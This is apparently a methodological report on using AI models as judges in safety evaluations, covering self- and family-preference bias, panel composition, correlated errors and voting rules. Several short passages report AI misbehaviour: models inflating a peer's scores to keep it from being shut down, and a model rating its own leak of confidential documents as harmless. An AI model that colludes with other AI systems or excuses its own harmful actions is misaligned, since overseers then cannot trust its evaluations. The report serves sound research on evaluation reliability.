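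This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. Similar training could make an answer both more predictable and more attractive to a judge, and good writing may be easier to predict. Familiarity also probably doesn't explain all of the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference persisted among the outputs that judges found most predictable. Its measure of self-preference, where 1 means none, was 1.48 on coding tasks but only 1.03 on health questions.

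Hiding the models' names seems to help only a little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which compared answers to medical questions, hiding them removed about 8% of the bias. Every judge still ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Even Qwen did this, though its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

Labels can bias a judge even when it has no writing style to go by. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated sets of story constraints chosen from a shared pool, rather than finished text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made the selection. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whoever had made it. Removing names is therefore worth doing, but it doesn't make a related judge equivalent to an unrelated one.

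### How much of the preference is justified

A judge that writes better answers than other models should prefer its own. Researchers have tried to remove this justified preference by looking only at cases where the judge's answer was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this method still exaggerates self-preference bias. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and may then choose its own wrong answer by chance.

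A control for self-preference replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave its own wrong answers a 48% chance of beating a correct one, and other models' wrong answers about 50%. Its apparently strong self-preference was due to difficulty with mathematics.

Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. In a repeat of the 2024 experiments on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured their own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior summaries. But some judges kept a large bias. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, for example, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points more than other models' wrong answers.

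This does not contradict the family preference in *Who Judges Matters*, because Awuni and colleagues also controlled for other judges' verdicts on the same answers. The related judge could still have noticed real merits that the others missed, so the researchers added human verdicts for 248 comparisons on which two annotators had agreed. If the extra support had reflected quality that people recognise, the family coefficient should have fallen, but it rose from 0.370 to 0.382. Subtler differences in quality could still explain part of the preference, because the annotators had agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

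Roytburg and colleagues also relied on other models to decide which answer was better in the open-ended tasks. The older estimates of self-preference are probably much too high, but there is good evidence that some self-preference is real.

### Do judges miss failures in their relatives?

Very few studies test whether judges favor related models in safety evaluations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, warns of a conflict of interest when a model judges a safety-filtered version of itself or of a close relative, but the evidence it cites is general work on self-preference. Preferring the style of an answer differs from overlooking instructions for a weapon, so a 7-point effect in one may not carry over to the other.

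*MHSafeEval* (2026) checked whether judges favoured models from their own family when assessing harmful replies by AI counsellors. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rejudged replies that GPT-4o mini had judged. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of replies from GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of those from Gemini 2.5, and the researchers concluded that there was no family pattern. However, agreement doesn't show which judge was more lenient. If each judge was more lenient towards the model from its own family, agreement could fall equally for both models. Comparing how often each judge flagged each model's replies would have been more informative.

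*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger hint of self-preference. Five models judged their own and one another's conversations with simulated mental health patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its own conversations 4.84 out of 5, while the other four judges gave them 4.33 on average. It gave every other model a lower score than the remaining judges did on average. But the scores combined safety with empathy and clinical quality, so they don't show that Claude overlooked dangerous replies.

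Khullar and colleagues came closest to testing for missed failures. They asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of an action, either in a new conversation or directly after the model had taken it. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed a malicious instruction when judging it in the original conversation as in a new one. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared to be its own earlier action.

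Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. Most judges in safety evaluations read transcripts in a new conversation, so they largely avoid this problem. But Khullar and colleagues used a model's verdict in a new conversation as their baseline, so they didn't test whether that verdict was too lenient.

Judges may also inflate scores for reasons unrelated to model family. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests in which models inflated a peer's scores to keep it from being shut down.

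A direct test would give the same human-labelled failures from two models to two judges, one related to one of the models and the other related to neither. Suppose the unrelated judge catches 80% of each model's failures, while the related judge catches 70% of its relative's failures and 85% of the other model's. Compared with the unrelated judge, the related judge is 10 points worse on its relative and 5 points better on the other model, so its leniency towards its relative is 15 points. With 100 failures from each model, the standard error would be about 8 points if the four rates were independent, so even an effect this large could be chance. The effort of collecting several hundred confirmed failures may partly explain why such tests are rare.

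A clean result from a related judge is worth checking. For example, KnownLieBench reports that GPT-5.5 told no lies, but the judge was GPT-5.1, from the same developer. The zero may well be correct, but confirming it with an unrelated judge would take little effort.

### How MUSE chose its judge

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept images as well as text against several kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4o wrote the attacks and was also one of the models under test. To choose a judge, the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same prompt and had each sort the responses from the same 190 turns into five categories, from full compliance to no usable response.

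GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 agreed on 83.7% of the turns, but GPT-4o rated 23 turns (12.1%) as full compliance and GPT-5.2 rated only 9 (4.7%). In all 14 turns where they disagreed about full compliance, GPT-4o was the judge that found it. If GPT-4o had judged one model and GPT-5.2 another, the two models' attack success rates could have differed by more than 7 percentage points even if the models had behaved the same way.

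Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 as the judge because it was more conservative than GPT-4o and was neither the attacker nor a model under test. This rules out self-preference but not family preference, since OpenAI also developed GPT-4o. The comparison between the two judges doesn't show that GPT-4o was lenient towards itself, because GPT-4o found more compliance than GPT-5.2 did in a sample drawn from all six models.

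The researchers then checked GPT-5.2 against human labels. It caught 94% of the responses that people called full compliance, but people agreed with only 58% of its compliance verdicts. They also compared it with WildGuard, a safety classifier from a different model family. The two agreed on 98.3% of responses to direct harmful requests, but on only 62.1% in the harder multi-turn attacks. The researchers did not compare GPT-5.2's errors on GPT-4o's responses with its errors on the other five models' responses in either check, so they did not test whether it is more lenient toward a model from its own family.

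### Why excluding related judges can backfire

A common rule is to drop a judge whenever it is related to the model it would score. This removes family preference, but it means that different models face different panels. Suppose three judges score three equally good models, each of which deserves a 7. One judge scores 0.3 too high, one is accurate and one scores 0.3 too low. With all three judges, every model gets a 7. If each model loses its own family's judge, the scores become:

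| Model | Offset of the excluded judge | Offsets of the remaining judges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | 0 and −0.3 | 6.85 |
| B | 0 | +0.3 and −0.3 | 7.00 |
| C | −0.3 | +0.3 and 0 | 7.15 |

Model C now leads Model A by 0.3, only because its relative was the strict judge. In general, when every model has one relative on a panel of *K* judges, exclusion creates a false gap of

difference between the excluded judges' offsets ÷ (*K* − 1)

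which here is 0.6 ÷ 2. Keeping all the judges creates a false gap of

difference between the two judges' family preferences ÷ *K*

If every judge favours its relative equally, this second gap is zero. For the gap to reach 0.3 in this example, one judge would have to favour its relative by 0.9 points more than another does. Excluding related judges is therefore worthwhile only if judges differ much more in favouritism than in strictness, or if some models have no relative on the panel.

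Zhu and colleagues' scores for answers to general questions show the same problem with real models. The table shows the rule applied to their three strongest models, scored from 1 to 10. The last column comes from modeling each score as the sum of a model's quality and a judge's offset, estimated only from scores judges gave to other models.

| Model | All five judges | Without its own judge | Without its own judge, corrected for strictness |
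|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 8.47 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 8.73 | 8.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 8.64 | 8.55 |

Simple exclusion moves Gemini from first place to third because Gemini loses the most lenient judge on the panel. Yet all three judges unrelated to either Gemini or GPT-5.2 scored Gemini slightly higher than GPT-5.2. The models are too close for their true order to be certain, but GPT-5.2's lead of 0.26 after exclusion comes from the change of panel.

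Excluding related judges does not always cause problems. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) found that it changed no rankings and moved scores by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. But two of the three models under test came from OpenAI and had the same judge excluded, while no judge on the panel was related to the third, a Llama model. Most of the gaps between the models were also much larger than 0.016.

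### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy is to use one unrelated judge for every model. All the models then face the same standard, although the judge may still make more errors on some than on others. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge five models, none of them from Anthropic. GPT-4o agreed with Claude's verdict on unsafe compliance for 95.2% of 250 responses, and a human check of 185 responses also showed high agreement (kappa of 0.86).

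An evaluator who compares models from all the leading developers may not find a strong judge that is unrelated to every model. The developer's name also doesn't always show whether a judge and a model are related. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of family preference in nine of 12 pairings of a judge and another model that were both built on Qwen. It therefore helps to check which model a judge was built from.

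A family-balanced panel has one judge from each family under test, and all of them score every model. This dilutes each judge's preference for its relative without removing it. With four judges, Gemma's preference of 8.4 points would add about 2.1 points to its relative's average, and Llama's 3.4 would add about 0.9. This 1.2-point difference is small unless the models' scores are very close. A model with no relative on the panel gets no such boost. In Petri 2.0, Claude, Gemini and GPT models had a relative among the three judges, while Grok 4 had none. Anthropic's reading of the Grok transcripts is therefore important support for the finding that Grok deceived users more.

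A balanced panel also doesn't protect against errors that judges from different families share. Awuni and colleagues advise evaluators to report how results change with the panel's composition. In their data, removing one family from a balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of the outcomes.

Excluding related judges and correcting for the strictness of the rest is harder to get right. The evaluator has to estimate each judge's strictness from transcripts of the same probe that several judges have scored, because a judge's strictness can change from one probe to another. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on Zhu and colleagues' general questions but one of the harshest on the mental health conversations. It is simpler to compare each pair of models using only judges unrelated to both, so that the same judges score both models.

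For most safety probes, a single unrelated judge is the best starting point, provided it agrees well with human labels. If no such judge is available, a balanced panel is usually safer than simply excluding related judges. A fixed offset describes a judge's strictness poorly when verdicts are yes-or-no, so the evaluator should measure each judge's sensitivity and specificity on each model under test. If there are enough labels to measure these well, there is much less reason to exclude a related judge, because its measured sensitivity already reflects any leniency towards related models.

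## How much a panel adds to a single judge

If even the best available judge misses failures, an evaluator can add more judges and take the majority verdict. The mathematical case for this dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his *jury theorem*. If every juror is right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is more reliable than a single juror and approaches certainty as the jury grows. With three judges that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

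0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

Nine such judges would reach the right verdict 98% of the time.

When judges are usually wrong, the theorem implies that adding more of them makes the majority vote less accurate. This matters in safety evaluations because a judge can be right about most transcripts and still wrong about most failures. Suppose three independent judges each catch 40% of cases of a subtle kind of sabotage. A majority vote catches only 35%, and with nine such judges it catches 27%. A lower voting threshold would avoid this loss but produce more false flags.

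### The 2024 result

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for panels of model judges. It compares a panel of three small models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, then the usual judge. The judges decided whether answers to three sets of factual questions contained the correct answer. The table shows the judges' agreement with human verdicts, measured by kappa.

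| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.873 (Haiku) |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel also matched a public ranking of chatbots based on human votes more closely than GPT-4 did, and it cost seven to eight times less to run.

The comparison with GPT-4 overstates the panel's advantage, though. When the researchers told GPT-4 not to overthink the question, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed over 70% of its gap to the panel. The panel's lead over its best member was never more than 0.014 on these questions, and on HotpotQA the panel scored below Haiku. The result is therefore good evidence that three cheap judges can replace an expensive one, but only weak evidence that a panel is better than its best member alone.

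### Judges that make the same mistakes

Condorcet's theorem assumes independent mistakes, and model judges often make the same ones. The *effective number of judges* expresses how much this costs. Record each judge's error on a transcript as 1 if its verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. If all *k* judges have the same error variance σ², and the errors of each pair have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the panel's average error is

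σ²/*k* × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A panel of *n* independent judges would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

effective number of judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The formula gives *k* when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. When the correlation differs between pairs, *r* is the average correlation. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for samples whose members resemble each other.

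Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a panel of nine judges with an average error correlation of 0.391:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128 ≈ 2.18

The nine judges therefore carried about as much information as two independent ones. With the same correlation, two judges count as 1.44 independent judges, three as 1.68 and five as 1.95. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, so expanding the panel from nine judges to a thousand would add the equivalent of less than half an independent judge.

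### Nine judges against the best of them

Kohli's panel came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each of the four tests used 1,000 items. In three of them, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, 100 people labeled every item, and their most common answer counted as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. The fourth test used items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers and the right choice is already known.

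Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would have been if the same judges had made their usual kinds of mistakes independently. The simulation accounted for some items being harder than others.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
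| Majority if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The best single judge clearly beat the panel on three of the tests. The panel led on MNLI by two items in a thousand, and an arbitrary rule decided 11 items on which the vote was tied.

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong about 51 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Some of these errors are debatable, since 36 of the 51 items came from the third of the test on which people disagreed most, and for 22 of the 51 no answer had the support of half the people. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the overlap, because the effective number of judges was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

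Choosing judges from different developers did not help much either. The errors of models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93.

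Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a panel of 32 judges on the same three language tasks. The panel counted as 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, no more than Kohli's panel of nine did. A different panel of 32 counted as 1.68 effective votes on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

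These figures depend on what the evaluator wants from the panel. Li and colleagues also measured how well the judges' votes reproduced the split of opinion among people, for example 60% for one label and 40% for another. On the language tasks, 32 judges reproduced the split as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, and on toxicity, as well as about 1.5 people would.

### Weighting the votes

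A simple majority counts every vote equally, even though some judges are better than others, so Kohli tested three ways of weighting the votes. One of them, *accuracy-weighted voting*, gives more weight to judges that did well on labelled items. It never changed the panel's accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The judges' accuracy on MNLI ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%, so their weights were nearly equal. If each judge's weight is its accuracy, the five weakest judges have a combined weight of 3.30 and the four strongest have 2.78, so four judges can never outvote the other five.

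The Dawid–Skene method needs no human labels. It estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of agreement on the panel, so it can go wrong when judges agree because they share a mistake. It lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on MNLI and raised it by 0.8 points on AlphaNLI. The gain on AlphaNLI closed about 11% of the gap between the ordinary majority and the simulated independent panel, and neither of these two methods closed a larger share of that gap on any test.

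The third method gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with other judges' errors. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI, so Kohli considered it too unstable to rely on.

By Kohli's figures, giving all the weight to the best judge would close 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench, far more than any of the three methods. Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome correlated errors is therefore too strong. However, it is hard to know which judge is best. Kohli picked it with the same labels that measured its accuracy, which probably overstates that accuracy slightly.

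Evaluators can also change who sits on the panel. Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 judges and found that the panel made up of the most accurate judges was never the best. Replacing one or two of its members with less accurate judges that made different mistakes raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The researchers chose and scored these panels on the same items, so part of the gain may be luck.

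### Better than the average member, not reliably better than the best

The 2024 and 2026 results are more consistent than the papers' titles suggest. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel beat its average member by 4.5 points but only matched its best. In the 2024 tests, the panel also beat its average member every time and scored close to its best, sometimes slightly higher.

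A panel helps protect against choosing a single judge that does poorly on the task at hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, with 84.2%. An evaluator who chose it for MNLI on that basis, since MNLI is the same kind of task, would have got 68.3%, compared with the panel's 72.0%. Evaluators who have validated the judges on the task at hand need this protection much less.

A small safety study shows the same pattern. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Two people rated each reply on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it validated the user's delusion, and then settled their disagreements to produce 448 labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with those labels at a kappa of 0.75, Qwen at 0.68 and Kimi at 0.56. The majority vote of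 the three scored 0.74, above their average of 0.66 but no better than Gemini alone.

Panels can also give more consistent verdicts, though not necessarily more accurate ones. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two panels of three judges contradicted themselves between 2% and 15% less than their best members did when comparing answers. Letting several copies of one model debate before judging mostly made the verdicts less consistent.

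### Do panels resist misleading wording?

Kohli's tests concern logic and answer quality, but judges may fail in other ways when they assess safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether superficial wording misleads safety judges. They gave 11 judges pairs of responses and asked which was safer. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one began by apologizing for being unable to answer, then answered anyway. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo picked the response with the apology so often that this response's wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points.

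The researchers then formed three juries. One had the larger model from each family and another had the smaller ones. The third had Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Command R Plus, partly because the first two of these models had opposite biases about the order of the responses. Misleading features affected this jury less than the other two, but apologies and the order of the responses still had an effect.

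The judges' individual results may explain this. Swapping the order of the responses shifted Llama's verdicts by 18 points towards the first position and Claude's by 16 points towards the second, so these two biases could partly cancel out. But both models strongly favoured apologies, and two judges with the same bias can outvote the third. Agreement with human labels was 70% to 71% for the three juries and 71% for Llama 3 70B alone. The researchers picked the third jury after seeing how its members did in the same tests, so the improvement might be smaller on new responses.

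### Different judges or three copies of one

In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether using different models in a panel itself helps. They formed all 20 possible panels of three from six small models and had each panel judge five models' responses to 5,000 prompts. For comparison, three copies of Llama-3.1-8B judged the same responses. The table gives the median of the 20 mixed panels.

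| Model under test | Sensitivity, mixed panels | Sensitivity, three copies | False-positive rate, mixed panels | False-positive rate, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues stress that the mixed panels' flags were more often correct for the two GLM models. For GLM-4-9B, for example, 52.5% were correct, against 43.6%. But the mixed panels also caught fewer of these models' harmful responses. For the two Qwen models, the mixed panels caught more harmful responses but raised more false flags. Variety did not improve both sensitivity and the false-positive rate for any model, so much of the effect looks like a change in strictness. The clearest sign of a real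 gain is for Qwen3.5-9B, where sensitivity rose by 32 points and the false-positive rate by only 8.

The reference labels came from a much larger Qwen model rather than from people. Another model checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 99, but the Qwen model had labeled only nine of the 100 responses harmful. The researchers also did not compare the panels with the best single judge for each model under test, the comparison an evaluator most needs.

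### Low agreement does not mean independent errors

Judges that often disagree might seem ideal if overlapping errors are the problem. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) used seven safety judges to give verdicts on about 563,000 responses. Their agreement was only 0.23 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges.

The two judges that agreed least were a general Claude judge and StrongREJECT, a rubric that scores how far a response complies with a harmful request. Their kappa was 0.033, barely better than chance. Both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so their disagreement must have come mainly from their instructions.

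Suppose a user asks for a bomb recipe and the model provides one that could not work. A judge that looks for compliance flags the response, while a judge that looks for usable dangerous information passes it. Both may have applied their own criterion correctly, so it would be a mistake to count their verdicts as two independent opinions on the same question. The majority verdict of seven such judges does not correspond to any stated criterion.

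Jeon and colleagues dealt with the disagreement by discarding every response that had between one and four votes for "harmful". Removing these disputed cases was bound to raise kappa, which rose to about 0.8, but the increase doesn't show that the remaining verdicts were right.

Disagreement can also mean that one judge detects something the others miss. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which deals with the psychological safety of chatbots, argues against averaging when one judge is an outlier on the most dangerous cases. Evaluators need human labels to tell whether the outlier is the best or worst judge on the panel.

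Judges that agree only moderately can still make many of the same errors. Kohli's judges agreed only moderately on all three language tasks (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.55 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet together they were equivalent to little more than two independent judges.

### Measuring the overlap on labelled transcripts

To measure how much the judges' errors overlap, an evaluator needs transcripts that people have labelled under one written criterion, and every candidate judge has to apply it too. The evaluator needs to calculate the overlap separately for failures and acceptable transcripts. If failures are rare and the evaluator pools the two groups, the result will mostly measure shared false flags and provide little information about shared misses.

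For two judges that miss shares *a* and *b* of the labelled failures,

error correlation = (share that both miss − *a* × *b*) ÷ √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

Suppose each judge misses 20 of 100 failures. The value of the second judge depends on how many of these misses are the same.

| Failures that both miss | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | First judge's misses that the second catches |
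|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.00 | 16 of 20 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 1.45 | 10 of 20 |
| 17 | 0.81 | 1.10 | 3 of 20 |

The last column is the most useful for a decision because it shows the most the second judge could add to the first one's catches. In the bottom row, no way of combining the verdicts can raise sensitivity above 83%. With more than two judges, the evaluator averages the correlations of all pairs and uses that average in the formula for the effective number.

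A high effective number is not enough to justify a panel. A judge that answers at random makes errors unrelated to the other judges' errors, so adding it raises the effective number but makes the verdicts worse. Justifying a panel therefore requires comparing its sensitivity and false-positive rate with those of the best single judge, preferably on labels that were not used to choose the panel or the judge.

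Kohli found that the estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 to 300 items. Safety evaluators will often need more items, because Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of the MNLI items, or roughly 65 errors per judge in 200 items. A judge that misses 20% of failures makes that many errors only after about 325 labelled failures.

Kohli also recommends caution when the effective number is less than half the size of the panel. This rule is much stricter for large panels. It applies to nine judges once their average correlation exceeds 0.125, but to three judges only once it exceeds 0.5.

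### When a second judge is worth paying for

Extra judges are usually most useful on the labelled sample. Running nine candidates on 300 labelled transcripts takes 2,700 calls, and running the best one on 10,000 test transcripts brings the total to 12,700. A panel of all nine would need 90,000 calls for the test transcripts alone, and in Kohli's tests it would usually have been less accurate than the best single judge. A second judge is worth adding to the full run if it catches enough of the first one's misses without adding more false flags than people can review.

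If there aren't enough labels to identify the best judge, a panel of three is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of relying on a bad one. There is little reason to use many more than three, because at Kohli's average correlation, going from three judges to nine triples the cost and adds half an effective vote.

A second judge can also show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of judge. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested a method for restoring safe behaviour in models that had lost some of it through further training. Three judges scored the responses by majority vote. When the researchers rescored the same responses with one judge at a time, some judges reversed the verdict on whether the method had made the smallest models safer. An evaluator who finds such a reversal should have people label the disputed responses before claiming that either version of the model is safer. Running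 the second judge on a random sample of transcripts from each model may be enough to reveal a reversal.

A second judge can also help decide which transcripts people should read. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the share of responses that were harmful rose with each additional judge that flagged them, so it makes sense to read transcripts on which the judges disagree. But people should also read some transcripts on which all the judges agree, because Kohli's nine judges were wrong in 29 of the 319 MNLI cases where they were unanimous.

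## Rules for combining several verdicts

When several judges read the same transcript, the evaluator needs a rule to combine their verdicts into one. The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of judges. In the example below, the same three judges produce 52 flags under one rule and 1,511 under another.

| Rule | The panel flags a transcript when | Error it reduces | Error it increases or leaves |
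|---|---|---|---|
| Any | at least one judge flags it | missed failures | more false flags |
| Majority | more than half of the judges flag it | both, if most judges are usually right and their errors differ | more misses of failures that most judges overlook |
| Unanimity | every judge flags it | false flags | more missed failures |
| Mean score | the average score reaches a cutoff | random scoring errors | one extreme score can decide the result |
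| Median score | the middle score reaches a cutoff | the effect of one extreme score | misses failures that only one judge notices |
| Human review | all judges flag it, or they disagree and a person confirms it | both, on disputed transcripts | leaves errors on which all judges agree |

With an odd number of judges, the median score reaches the cutoff exactly when a majority of the individual scores do, so using the median gives the same result as a majority vote. The mean can give a different result. With a cutoff of 7, scores of 10, 6 and 6 have a mean of 7.3 and a median of 6, so only the mean flags the transcript. Scores of 9, 8 and 2 have a mean of 6.3 and a median of 8, so only the median flags it.

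"Unanimous" can mean opposite things in different papers. If every judge must reject an output before it counts as a failure, the panel is lenient. If every judge must approve an output for it to pass, one objection is enough to reject it, so the rule is the same as the "any" rule.

### Three judges and 10,000 transcripts

Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain real failures, and three judges each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. If their errors are independent, the panel flags these shares of the transcripts:

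- **Any:** 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% of failures and 1 − 0.95³ = 14.26% of acceptable transcripts
- **Majority:** 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of failures and 0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.725% of acceptable transcripts
- **Unanimity:** 0.8³ = 51.2% of failures and 0.05³ = 0.0125% of acceptable transcripts

Multiplying by 100 failures and 9,900 acceptable transcripts gives the counts.

Now suppose that on half of the transcripts of each type, all three judges give a copy of the same single judge's verdict. On that half, the panel performs like a single judge whatever the rule, so each count is halfway between the count for three independent judges and the count for a single judge. The "any" rule then catches (99.2 + 80) ÷ 2 ≈ 90 failures and raises (1,412 + 495) ÷ 2 ≈ 953 false flags.

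| Rule | Failures caught, independent errors | False flags, independent errors | Failures caught, half copied | False flags, half copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80 | 495 | 80 | 495 |
| Any | 99 | 1,412 | 90 | 953 |
| Majority | 90 | 72 | 85 | 283 |
| Unanimity | 51 | 1 | 66 | 248 |

Copying half of the verdicts produces an error correlation of 0.5, somewhat more than the average of 0.39 that Kohli measured, so the right-hand columns are probably closer to a real panel. Copying harms unanimity most, because requiring more judges to agree does not remove a false flag that all of them raise. The share of unanimity's flags that are correct falls from 98% with independent errors to 21% with copying, slightly below the 23% under majority.

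### When one objection is enough

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested the "any" rule on database queries. Six open-weight models each wrote one query for each of 82 requests about an online shop, for a total of 492 queries. The researchers ran each query on ten databases and counted it as correct only if its results matched those of a human-written query on all ten. The same six models then served as judges in every possible committee of one to six members. A committee accepted a query only if every member called it correct.

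Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best pairs and trios were only slightly better, accepting nearly all the correct queries and up to about 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries but rejected more correct ones.

A committee's performance also depended on which model wrote the query. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models often appeared in the best committees overall. Judging alone, the larger one had a Youden's J above 0.8 on queries from CodeLlama 34B and just under 0.8 on those from CodeGemma 7B. CodeLlama could not tell its own correct queries from its wrong ones (J of about 0). Some pairs that included a strong model had a J close to 1 on that model's queries and a much lower J on other models' queries. But strong models wrote few wrong queries, so a J near 1 may be based on only a handful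 of them.

Ullah and Serwadda recommend choosing judges that are good at writing queries themselves. But in their own results, CodeGemma was among the five best writers and was the worst single judge, with a J near or below zero for almost every model. Measuring each committee's errors on each model under test is safer. The study did not try majority voting, so it can't show whether another rule would have done better.

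Evaluators can also set a threshold between "any" and majority. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most of the judges approved over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. Lowering the threshold helped because the judges were lenient, but the researchers needed human labels to find the best threshold.

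Missing verdicts can also distort the result. In the same study, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable, and the majority rule treated a missing approval much like a rejection. The rule's largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback fell from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8 after the researchers recovered most of the missing verdicts. The four-objection rule's results barely changed, because it doesn't count a missing verdict as an objection.

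A small medical study gives weaker support for the "any" rule. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) removed part of a user's last message and checked whether models noticed that they lacked information. Four judges and two independent clinicians assessed 50 replies. Requiring all four judges to approve a reply agreed better with the stricter clinician (kappa of 0.56) than requiring only two (0.30). But Grok 4.3 alone did about as well as the stricter rule (0.55), and the rule's advantage almost disappeared with the other clinician's labels. With only 50 replies, any of these differences could be due to chance.

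### When every run must fail

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had the opposite problem of too many false flags. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that the company's judges flagged 140,000 failures in six months and that a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. In one case, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day after a vendor upgraded a judge model, although the product had not become less accurate.

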